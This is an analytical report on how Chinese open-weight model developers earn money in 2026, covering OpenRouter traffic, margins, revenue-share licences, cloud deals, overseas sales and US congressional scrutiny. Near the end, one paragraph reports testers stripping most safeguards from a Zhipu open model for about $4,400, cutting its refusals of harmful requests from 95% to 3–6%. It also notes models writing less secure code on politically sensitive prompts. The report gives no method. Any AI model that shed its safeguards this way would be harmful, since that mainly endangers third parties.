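Two DeepSeek models were the most popular on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, ranking first and second for the fifth week in a row, according to Yicai. But Wu and Ho estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. 张 reports this estimate without explaining how they made it or which customers it covers.

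DeepSeek's revenue can be used to check the 8% figure. Its annualised revenue was about $1 billion in September, and about nine tenths of its income came from its API in July, which implies about $900 million a year from the API. If that were 8% of all spending on its models, customers would be spending more than $11 billion a year on them. That is about as much as the six leading Chinese developers together earn from AI. It also looks too high for the American market, where open-weight models from all countries receive only 4% of companies' spending on models. Even 4% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $105 billion would be about $4 billion.

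The 8% therefore probably covers part of the market, such as marketplace sales, or includes spending that isn't sales revenue, such as hardware that companies buy to run the models themselves. It isn't a sound basis for estimating how much DeepSeek would earn if it closed its models.

OpenRouter's token count is easier to interpret. Other hosts handled about 70% of the tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the 24 hours before 16 September, according to EconoTimes, leaving DeepSeek with about 30%. If DeepSeek also received only 8% of the spending on that model, its average price would have to be about a fifth of what the other hosts charged. That gap is implausibly wide, so the two figures probably cover different groups of customers. Both suggest that DeepSeek gets less than a third of the business for its models when customers can easily choose another host.

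This has been going on since at least 2025. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models on other hosts had risen nearly 20-fold since R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the tokens fell every month. DeepSeek was losing these customers despite its very low price.

### Why DeepSeek still earns a wide margin

DeepSeek earns high margins on the tokens it sells. 张 puts the gross margin on its V4 models at 70 to 80%, and 虎嗅网, citing Rhodium Group, puts the margin on its API at about 83% in July 2026, close to Anthropic's. Competition should shrink a margin that wide unless other hosts have much higher costs or DeepSeek's customers have other reasons to stay.

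A host can lower its cost per token by keeping its chips busy. Suppose a server costs $16 an hour and can generate 40 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then cost 40 cents if the server is always full and $1.60 if it is a quarter full. At a price of $1.60 per million tokens, the host earns a 75% margin on the full server and none on the other.

DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing for training, which 张 gives as a main reason for its high margin, along with more efficient serving. This probably helps because a small group of chips serves all the customers and so stays nearly full. When demand drops, DeepSeek can also use spare chips for training, whereas a company that only hosts models may have to leave them idle. But part of the effect is accounting, because gross margin excludes the cost of training, which is most of DeepSeek's spending on computing.

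A host can also save money by having each server answer many requests at once, but each user then waits longer. SemiAnalysis attributed DeepSeek's loss of users in 2025 to trade-offs of this kind. A programmer whose agent makes hundreds of requests may pay more for a faster host. Answering many requests at once may therefore explain both DeepSeek's low costs and its small share of its own models' traffic.

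The developer's earnings still depend heavily on its margin. If all hosts charged the same price, $100 of spending on DeepSeek V4 Pro through OpenRouter would bring DeepSeek about $30 in sales and, at a 75% margin, $22 in gross profit. The same spending on GLM-5 would bring Zhipu $25 in sales but only about $6 in gross profit, at its 24.6% API margin from the first half of 2026.

### Whether other developers could copy DeepSeek

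Other developers and the companies that host DeepSeek's models can copy some of what it does. A model designed to need less computing is cheaper for everyone who runs it, because the design comes with the weights. DeepSeek also shares some of its engineering. On 30 September it released software components for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to EconoTimes. A developer can keep a cost advantage only through things it doesn't publish, such as how it divides work among its chips and how busy it keeps them.

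Zhipu's costs are much higher. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 75 cents on serving for every dollar of API sales. To reach a 75% margin at the same prices, it would have to cut that cost by two thirds. More customers might lower the cost by keeping its servers full, but the best chips are harder for Chinese companies to buy. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Chinese-made chips handled every request during the GLM-5.3-Flash trial. Hosts outside China can use newer American chips, which may be one reason eight of them could undercut Zhipu.

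Raising prices would be quicker. If Zhipu doubled its prices and its costs stayed the same, its margin would rise to about 62%. But other hosts could keep selling its open-weight models at the old price, so a price rise would work best for models whose weights Zhipu hasn't released.

Zhipu could also release the weights later, which would leave it as the only seller for a while. It delayed publishing the weights of the larger GLM-5.3, citing cybersecurity risk. If Zhipu's share of GLM-5.3-Flash tokens fell steadily from 88% to 22% over the first 20 days, it handled a little over half of them in that period. Waiting 20 days to publish the weights could therefore have nearly doubled its sales in that time, if customers had been willing to use a closed model. A licence that charges large hosts could protect its income for longer, if Zhipu could enforce it.

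## Licences that charge large companies and leave small users free

The MIT licence, which Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3-Flash, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, as long as every copy carries the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, gives much the same freedom. It adds an explicit right to use the author's patents and requires people to mark the files they change. Both licences give large companies and small users the same rights.

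In 2026 several Chinese developers began to set different licence terms for large companies. They wanted to recover some of the income that other companies earn from hosting their free weights, without driving away the small users who make a model popular.

### Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3

Moonshot at first required large companies only to display its model's name. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with this one extra condition, which applied to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue (quoted in Willison, 2026).

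Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, kept that condition and added a commercial one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face contains the full licence. A company must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if both of these are true:

- The company or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving outsiders access to a language model and real control over its inputs, settings or training data.
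- The company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. The definition of Model as a Service also excludes finished products that use the model only within particular features, and services that only pass requests to models on other companies' machines.

Three invented companies show how the terms work:

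| Company | Group revenue over 12 months | Use of Kimi K3 | Agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up host | $8 million | Sells access through an API | No |
| Large cloud company | $30 billion | Sells access through an API | Yes, before its first sale |
| Bank | $5 billion | Runs it for its own staff | No |

The cloud company needs an agreement even if it expects to earn only $1,000 from Kimi K3, because the whole group's revenue counts. The start-up owes nothing until its own revenue passes $20 million, but it would need an agreement immediately if the cloud company bought it. The bank's size doesn't matter because the bank doesn't sell access to models.

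If the bank put Kimi K3 in its mobile app to explain transactions to customers, the use would no longer be internal. The bank probably still wouldn't need an agreement, because the model would work inside one feature, but a large enough app would have to display the name "Kimi K3". If the bank let business customers send the model their own prompts through an API, it would have to sign an agreement.

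The licence sets no price. As 钛媒体 points out, passing $20 million starts a negotiation rather than triggering an automatic 30% charge. The game engine Unreal, by contrast, charges a published royalty once a game's sales pass a threshold.

The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. That may be true in the US, but 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the clause mainly affects large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu.

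### Alibaba, MiniMax and an older rule from Meta

Licences that exempt smaller companies are older than Kimi. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date had to ask Meta for a licence. Only a handful of technology companies were that big. Alibaba set a similar limit of 100 million monthly users for its first Qwen models, and later dropped it for many of its releases. The 2026 licences are based on revenue and type of business instead of user numbers. This makes them better suited to charging hosts, because a host can earn a lot from a few thousand customers.

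Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold than Kimi K3's, at $50 million of group revenue, but it covers more kinds of business. Besides model access, it applies to "AI Work Assistants", mainly tools for programming and office work. According to 虎嗅网, the licence lists Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples and excludes translation and shopping apps. A large company can therefore build a translation app on Qwen3.8-Max without Alibaba's permission, but it has to negotiate to offer a competitor to Qoder.

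The smaller Qwen3.8-27B remains under Apache 2.0, and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that a compressed version can run on a laptop. Few people need a host for a model that size, so Alibaba gives up little hosting income by leaving it free. Alibaba also withholds part of the larger model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the downloadable version handles only text and lacks the million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

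MiniMax's April 2026 licence for M2.7 barred all commercial use without written permission. Two months later, the company released M3 under looser terms that require permission only for commercial products earning more than $20 million a year. Smaller commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send one email.

| Model | Who needs permission | Revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | None |
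| MiniMax M2.7 | Every commercial user | None |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | The product's |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access above $20 million in 12 months | The whole group's |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of model access or AI work assistants above $50 million in 12 months | The whole group's |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All sellers of model access or AI work assistants | None |

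Because the licences differ in whose revenue counts, a cloud giant could launch M3 as a new service and pay nothing until that service earned $20 million a year, but it would need Moonshot's agreement from the first day to offer Moonshot's model. For the bank, M3 is the riskier choice because MiniMax's licence has no exemption for internal use and its definition of commercial use includes supporting a company's operations. A staff tool earns nothing itself, but the banking services it supports may earn billions. A developer commenting on Hugging Face complained that, read strictly, the licence would require permission for almost everything.

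Some restrictions depend on location rather than income. MiniMax excludes users in the US, the European Union, the UK and South Korea from its video model H3. The company attributes the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios and the others mainly to changing regulation.

### What a revenue share does to prices

A share of the host's revenue raises the lowest price at which the host can sell without losing money:

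lowest price = cost of serving / (1 − share)

Suppose that serving a million tokens costs 60 cents, as in the earlier example, and that competition pushes the price down to that level. If every host had to pay the developer 30% of its revenue, the lowest price would rise to about 86 cents, and the developer would receive about 26 cents. If the developer matched that price on its own API, it would also keep about 26 cents after the cost of serving. Whoever served the customer, the developer would recover about two thirds of the 40 cents it had hoped to spend on research.

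Developers with thin margins gain most from licences that give them a share of other hosts' sales. Zhipu kept about 25 cents of each dollar of API sales in the first half of 2026, so it would earn more from a 30% share of another host's sales than from making those sales itself. DeepSeek keeps about 75 cents, so it would earn more by selling directly.

This protection disappears if the customer can switch to a similar model that hosts sell without paying a share. At 86 cents per million tokens, Kimi K3 would have to be worth at least 26 cents more to the customer than an MIT-licensed model that sells for 60 cents.

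### Deals and payments in 2026

Moonshot asked for up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from services based on Kimi K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises an August Reuters report. People in the industry had generally considered 20% the upper limit, 钛媒体 reports.

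Smaller partners had already signed. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced on 20 July that it would share token revenue with Moonshot. The American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a paid agreement that covers permission to use the weights, help with running the model efficiently and early access to the next model.

Amazon added Kimi K3 to Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, on 21 September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that Amazon will pay Moonshot a share based on use and Alibaba's Bailian platform has a similar arrangement. On 6 October Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on similar terms, according to 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*. Zhipu has also signed with Bailian and several foreign clouds, and Huawei Cloud intends to follow. The companies haven't disclosed the rates, so it isn't known whether anyone agreed to 30%.

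Goldman Sachs had forecast deals like these in July, when it said Chinese developers could move to "paid weights", charging cloud platforms while everyone else continues to download the models for free (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

By October Goldman had raised its forecast for Zhipu's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion, partly because of the new cloud terms, according to 金融界's *智谱GLM-5.3接入亚马逊云科技Bedrock，智谱与多家云厂商达成收入分成安排* (2026). Those terms probably explain only part of the extra $500 million, because at a 30% share hosts would have to sell about $1.7 billion of Zhipu's models a year to produce it, nearly as much as Zhipu's entire annualised revenue in September.

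The amount paid under these licences by early December 2026 is not public. Zhipu's latest accounts end in June, before the cloud deals began, and in September Moonshot was still preparing to list its shares. Zhipu's full-year results will be the first real evidence of what the licences earn, if the company reports revenue shares separately. At a 30% share, hosts would have to sell about $333 million of Kimi K3 a year for Moonshot to earn $100 million. That $100 million would add a tenth to Moonshot's annualised revenue of about $1 billion.

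### Copyright, tracing and freer models

Licences like Moonshot's rest on copyright, which binds even people who never signed a contract. American copyright law generally requires a human author, but a model's weights are produced by an automated training process. 张 reports that this leaves the legal position unsettled. If courts decided that copyright doesn't cover weights, a host that obtained a copy from a third party might owe Moonshot nothing.

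A signed contract avoids much of this uncertainty, because the host has agreed to pay whatever the legal status of the weights. It can also impose rules on the host's customers. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to develop competing AI systems. The public licence for Kimi K3 has no such rule, so a company that downloads the weights has more freedom than one that rents the model through Databricks. Large cloud companies have other reasons to sign, including access to the next model and avoiding a lawsuit. Small hosts abroad have less reason to fear a lawsuit, but many of them fall below the licence's threshold anyway.

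Licensors can also struggle to find out which companies use a model and whether their revenue passes the threshold. Cloud platforms, the main targets, are the easiest to find because they advertise the models they sell by name. Moonshot would have more trouble identifying a company that retrained Kimi K3 and sold it under another name.

Even a partner's sales can be hard to measure. A host that sells tokens one model at a time can easily calculate what Kimi K3 earned, but Amazon and Microsoft sell large customers annual contracts that combine discounts, reserved computing and many AI products. If a customer pays $30 million for such a contract, the parties have to agree how much of that to attribute to Kimi. Moonshot needs usage records to check that amount, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. According to 钛媒体, these questions were holding up Moonshot's talks in early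 September.

Stricter terms may also push developers to other models. A user on Hugging Face objected that Kimi K3 was "a licensable model essentially" and shouldn't be called open-weight. It is open-weight, but it isn't open source by standard definitions, which don't allow limits on commercial use. MiniMax relaxed its terms within two months, and users thanked it for listening to complaints about M2.7. This suggests that a model maker without a clear lead can't make its terms too strict.

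Moonshot seems to have had less trouble. By September more than ten outside companies offered Kimi K3, including Together AI and Fireworks, though it isn't clear how many had signed agreements. A host has little choice if its customers want that model. The risk of losing hosts is greater for models in the middle of the market, because hosts can offer GLM-5.3-Flash or DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence instead.

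### What happened when database companies did this

Software companies have had the same dispute with cloud platforms since 2018. 虎嗅网 compares the new AI licences with those of MongoDB (a database), Elastic (a search engine for companies' data) and HashiCorp (tools for managing servers). All three companies changed their terms because cloud companies were selling services based on their free software.

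MongoDB's 2018 licence requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code for the whole service, which no large cloud company wants to do. Amazon responded a few months later with its own database, which accepts many of the same commands. When Elastic changed its licence in 2021, Amazon took the last free version and developed it as a separate product, OpenSearch. When HashiCorp changed its licence in 2023, other companies and programmers responded by creating OpenTofu in the same way.

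None of these companies came to depend on licence fees from the big clouds. MongoDB's revenue grew from under $300 million in the year it changed its licence to about $2 billion six years later, when about 70% came from Atlas, its own hosted service. The licence probably helped by keeping out direct copies, but MongoDB still had to sell a good service.

AI developers have an advantage that MongoDB lacked, because hosts need their next release. Amazon's programmers could keep improving an old version of a search engine, but turning last year's weights into a leading model requires expensive new training. But an OpenRouter customer can change models almost immediately, while moving a company's data to another database can take months. A revenue share is therefore most secure for a developer that keeps releasing models people specifically ask for.

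### Free weights and a more expensive API

DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence but raised its API prices. On 13 August 2026 it published new weights for V4 Pro and introduced different prices for busy and quiet hours. The busy-hour price of a million output tokens, the text the model writes, rose from 6 to 27 yuan (about $4).

Peak pricing suits a company with a limited number of chips. Customers who need an answer immediately pay more, and those with work that can wait have a reason to send it at night. DeepSeek gets more income from its busiest hours without buying extra chips that would stand idle at other times.

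Other hosts can still sell the same model, which weakens this approach. According to leaked notes from a meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek sets prices to recover its costs in ten months and that outside hosts couldn't match its costs. That argument was more convincing before DeepSeek raised its prices. A host that spends 12 yuan to produce a million tokens would have lost money at DeepSeek's old price. It can now charge 20 yuan, undercut DeepSeek at peak hours and keep 8 yuan. A month after the price rise, other hosts had most of V4 Pro's traffic on OpenRouter, though DeepSeek's share was already falling in 2025.

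Other developers may not be able to copy DeepSeek's price increase. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that over the six months to November some Chinese developers cut API prices by as much as 99%, while at least one tried to match the prices of the leading foreign models.

Zhipu uses both approaches. 钛媒体 says Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence because it depends on its own API, which it hopes users of the free model will later pay for. But Zhipu has lost most of the Flash traffic on OpenRouter, which is evidence against that hope, at least for customers who compare prices. For the larger GLM-5.3, whose weights it initially held back, Zhipu has relied on revenue shares with Amazon and other cloud providers.

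## Whether popularity abroad turns into sales

A Chinese developer whose users at home pay little can look for customers in richer countries, and releasing free weights is a cheap way to become known there. Foreign programmers and companies now use Chinese models heavily, but much of the money they spend on these models goes to American hosting and cloud companies.

### Half of OpenRouter's tokens

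In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models handled 86.7 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, and American models handled 19 trillion. Chinese models had led for 24 weeks in a row, including that one, according to Chu in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In February their share was 6 to 13%.

These totals leave out 66 trillion tokens, probably because they cover only the most popular models. The five leading Chinese models handled 81.8 trillion tokens, so if the totals covered every model, all the other Chinese models on the site would have shared less than 5 trillion. The 19 trillion figure therefore understates American use. But even if American models handled all the missing tokens, their total would be only about 85 trillion, slightly less than the Chinese total.

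Much of this traffic brings in very little money. A programmer's AI agent sends the same files and conversation to the model with each request, and the host can reuse its earlier work on that text. Hosts call this a cache read and charge very little for it. In September, cache reads made up about 90% of the traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and cost around 0.6 US cents per million tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

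V4.1 Flash led the October ranking with 41 trillion tokens. If nine tenths were still cache reads, customers paid about $220,000 for those. The other 4.1 trillion would have cost about $2 million at 50 cents per million, Zhipu's price for output from GLM-5.3-Flash, a rival model. On those assumptions, the most popular model on OpenRouter earned its hosts about $2.3 million in total that week, or $120 million a year. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs roughly $10 per million tokens, according to Fortune, so $2.3 million would buy less than a quarter of a trillion of its tokens, before any discounts.

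Many of OpenRouter's customers choose models based on price. In September, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but none of the five most capable models were. OpenRouter's usage ranking therefore shows which models programmers choose when they want good value.

### Downloads and copies

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the year to November 2026, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). MiniMax said people had downloaded its video model H3 more than 24 million times within a month of its 31 July release, and had published over 300 models based on it, according to Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026).

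Download counts overstate the number of users, because one company's computers may download the same file many times. Downloads can also come from places where the developer has no chance of making a sale. MiniMax's H3 is one of the most downloaded models of 2026, but because of exclusions in its licence, it can't legally bring MiniMax customers in the US or the European Union.

App downloads are closer to sales because people can subscribe in the app. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that Moonshot's app had about 930,000 downloads in the week after the company released Kimi K3, including 86,000 in the US. The US figure was nearly five times the previous week's. But Moonshot paused new subscriptions, so it couldn't sell to many of those people while interest was highest.

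### American companies that use Chinese models

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and running costs of at least $5,000.

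Some companies sell products built on Chinese weights under their own names. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. The legal software company Harvey, which used to customise closed American models, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Anthropic's Claude. Fortune reported the Harvey and Thomson Reuters decisions in August 2026.

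These companies have practical uses for the models and can afford to pay for them. Yet Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any of them.

### Why cautious customers pay the developer least

A company worried about Chinese access to its data will avoid a Chinese developer's app and API. In April 2025 a House committee alleged that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data back to China, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. If the company runs the free weights on American machines instead, the data never reaches the developer, and neither does any payment. Suppose the company spends $100 on using a Chinese model:

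| Where the model runs | Who handles the data | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer | $100 |
| A cloud company that shares revenue | The cloud company | $30, if the share is 30% |
| A host using an MIT-licensed model | The host | Nothing |
| The company's own servers | The company | Nothing |

The developer's paid products therefore raise the most suspicion. Better security promises may not help much, because a customer who trusts nobody can already use the weights without putting its data at risk.

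American hosts have built large businesses on this demand. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large firms, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to the investor Cynthia Zhang in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). That is about what DeepSeek or Moonshot earned in September from customers worldwide. Some of Fireworks' revenue may come from models made outside China, and it may pay Moonshot to use Kimi K3.

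Not all of this is lost income for the developers. If Alibaba had kept Qwen closed, Airbnb would probably have chosen another model rather than send guests' messages to Alibaba. Many cautious companies that use free weights would never have paid for the API. A developer can earn from such a company only if a provider the company trusts passes on part of the payment, so the new deals with cloud companies matter more in the US than in China.

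### Overseas revenue at four developers

MiniMax publishes the clearest figures. It earned $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to Bu in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Overseas revenue more than tripled from a year earlier, but its share of total revenue fell from 71.8% to 60.8% because mainland revenue grew even faster, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million.

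This doesn't fit well with Graylin and colleagues' claim that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. Foreign customers still supplied 57% of the dollar increase in MiniMax's revenue, but the mainland is becoming more important.

Much of MiniMax's foreign income also has little to do with free weights. Its apps, including Talkie and Hailuo, earned $42.6 million in the half-year. If all of that came from abroad, the platform that sells API access earned about $28 million of the $71 million in foreign income. The platform earned more than that abroad if some app revenue came from China, but the figure is probably nearer $28 million than $71 million because Talkie is aimed at foreign users. Business customers have since become more important, providing about 80% of MiniMax's annualised revenue in August, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*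 (2026).

Zhipu earned a far smaller share of its revenue abroad, only 9.8% in 2025, according to Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. That was about 71 million yuan, or $10 million. The company earned most of its money that year by installing models for Chinese clients.

By August 2026 Zhipu's API business alone had reached annualised revenue of $1.6 billion, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). If 9.8% of that still came from abroad, foreign customers would be paying about $160 million a year. If the share were 60.8%, as at MiniMax, they would be paying nearly $1 billion. The range matters because Zhipu is the largest of the four companies by revenue.

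Zhipu has also been recruiting staff to sell to large companies in the US, and it supplies models for Malaysia's national AI platform. A foreign government that wants its own AI system may pay for installation and support even though the weights are free, much as Zhipu's Chinese clients did.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, so there is less evidence. Li (2026), in *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said its paying users overseas had increased by 400% and its products had reached more than 180 countries. That is five times as many paying users, but we can't estimate revenue without the starting number.

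DeepSeek, which develops the most popular model on OpenRouter, earned 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from The Information cited in Fortune. Even if all of that had come from abroad, it would be about as much as MiniMax earned abroad in six months.

### The House report and other political limits

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

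The chairs made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

These are recommendations, and some would need action by Congress to become binding. A ban would cost Chinese developers less than its scope suggests. Alibaba earns nothing when a federal contractor runs Qwen on its own machines, so it would lose no revenue if the contractor had to stop. Chinese developers would lose revenue from deals such as Amazon's with Moonshot and Zhipu, particularly if companies that sell to both government and private customers dropped all Chinese models to keep their rules simple. A bill of materials could also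 drive away buyers by revealing that a product contains a Chinese model.

DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one inside a larger system might take six months. Carriers, by contrast, had to remove Huawei's physical equipment from their networks. The chairs answer that people can adapt, rename and pass on a model until its origin is hard to trace, and Composer 2 shows that this can happen.

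The chairs also warn about flaws in the weights. Bot Mutiny's summary cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. It also describes testers who removed most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for about $4,400, after which the model refused between 3 and 6% of harmful requests, down from 95%. A company may worry about insecure code in its own products. Removing the safeguards mainly endangers other people, but it gives governments a reason to act.

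Zhipu is on the US entity list, but that alone doesn't forbid American companies from buying from it, so Amazon could start offering GLM-5.3 in October. Still, a company's lawyers may prefer a supplier that isn't on the list. Moonshot could face similar trouble. In July the Trump administration accused it of using "covert" methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of further sanctions, as Chan and O'Brien reported. Beijing calls such accusations groundless.

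Governments have acted fastest against apps, as with the state bans on DeepSeek. By April 2025 the White House was reportedly considering banning government employees from using DeepSeek's R1 model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In Europe, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and in June Berlin's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. The lawyer Gu Zhaoqin told Yicai Global that foreign regulators and consumers have genuine privacy concerns, but that some of the obstacles are trade protectionism.

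Congress may also try to give companies an American alternative. In September lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But the best American open-weight model came only tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the House investigators reviewed.

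American policy can also push customers towards Chinese models. US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks in mid-2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 soon after the controls began. A foreign company that has lost access to a closed American model may value an open-weight one because no government can switch it off.

### Companies that don't care where a model comes from

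The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues in *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* that many customers increasingly treat models as a commodity and won't pay several times more for one built in California. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told Chan and O'Brien that more than 90% of people don't need the strongest American models, only "something good enough".

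DoorDash's code reviewer gives simple work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Fable 5. The company's researchers found that the pair did better than its previous all-Anthropic system and cost less, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test*.

The commodity view explains why Chinese models spread despite Washington's warnings, but it also implies weaker income for their developers. A customer who chose Kimi because it was cheap has no reason to stay when another model is cheaper. The Global Times article quotes the analyst Tian Feng, who thought DeepSeek's October lead was especially impressive because the company had raised its flagship prices in August. But the model in first place was V4.1 Flash, the light model with a very low price for repeated text, not the flagship.

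American developers still sell a lot to companies that could switch. Among Ramp's customers, the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July 2026 to 43.5%, and OpenAI's share rose slightly to 39.7%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. But he saw a limit to what businesses will pay, because Fable 5 made up only 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models.

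### What foreign customers pay the developers

Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had combined annualised revenue of about $4.6 billion in September 2026. If 60.8% of it came from abroad, as at MiniMax in the first half of the year, foreign customers were paying them about $2.8 billion a year. If Zhipu's overseas share was still 9.8% and the other three companies' was 60.8%, foreign customers were paying about $1.9 billion. These estimates are only 2 to 3% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Chinese models handle at least half of OpenRouter's tokens.

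The estimate leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which also sell AI abroad, but it includes sales that don't depend on free weights, such as Talkie subscriptions. Publishing their weights probably brings the four developers well under $2 billion a year in extra foreign income, with most of the uncertainty coming from Zhipu and Moonshot. That is small given how popular the models are, but it is growing quickly for such young companies. MiniMax earned almost as much abroad in the first half of 2026 as it earned worldwide in 2025.

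## Whether developers can keep paying for free models

Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because both listed their shares in January 2026. In the first half of that year, each spent more than twice its revenue on research. Whether developers like these can keep giving models away depends on how fast their sales catch up with their spending, and on who covers the shortfall until then.

### Annualised revenue in September 2026

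Rhodium Group and Epoch AI both compared the Chinese developers with OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Their estimates of annualised revenue, in billions of dollars, are close:

| Developer | Rhodium Group, September | Epoch AI, October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Zhipu | 1.6–1.8 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 1 |
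| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1 |

China Money Network gives Rhodium's company figures in English, and 张 gives Epoch AI's. The two sets of figures differ mainly on DeepSeek. Rhodium valued DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue, so a valuation of $74 billion implies revenue of about $450 million. That matches DeepSeek's sales in July. Epoch AI's figure is for September, after DeepSeek raised its API prices, so both figures may be right for their respective months.

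鞭牛士 reports $1.6 billion in August for Zhipu, but the company told investors the higher figure. Rhodium's $10.7 billion total for China also includes Kuaishou, which makes Kling.

These figures are already out of date. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of November. According to 虎嗅网, the New York Times reported in September that Anthropic's would pass $100 billion by the end of 2026. If it does, the six Chinese developers would need about $15 billion to keep their share at a tenth, up from $11 billion in September. Some are growing fast enough to help, including Zhipu, whose annualised revenue was only $74 million in January.

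### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

The accounts show what these sales leave over. This table converts Zhipu's figures to dollars:

| Company and period | Revenue, $ million | Gross profit, $ million | Gross margin | Adjusted loss, $ million | Adjusted loss per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | 105 | 43 | 41.0% | 460 | $4.40 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 142 | 37 | 26.4% | 292 | $2.10 |
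| MiniMax, 2025 | 79 | 20 | 25.4% | 251 | $3.20 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 117 | 21 | 17.9% | 293 | $2.50 |

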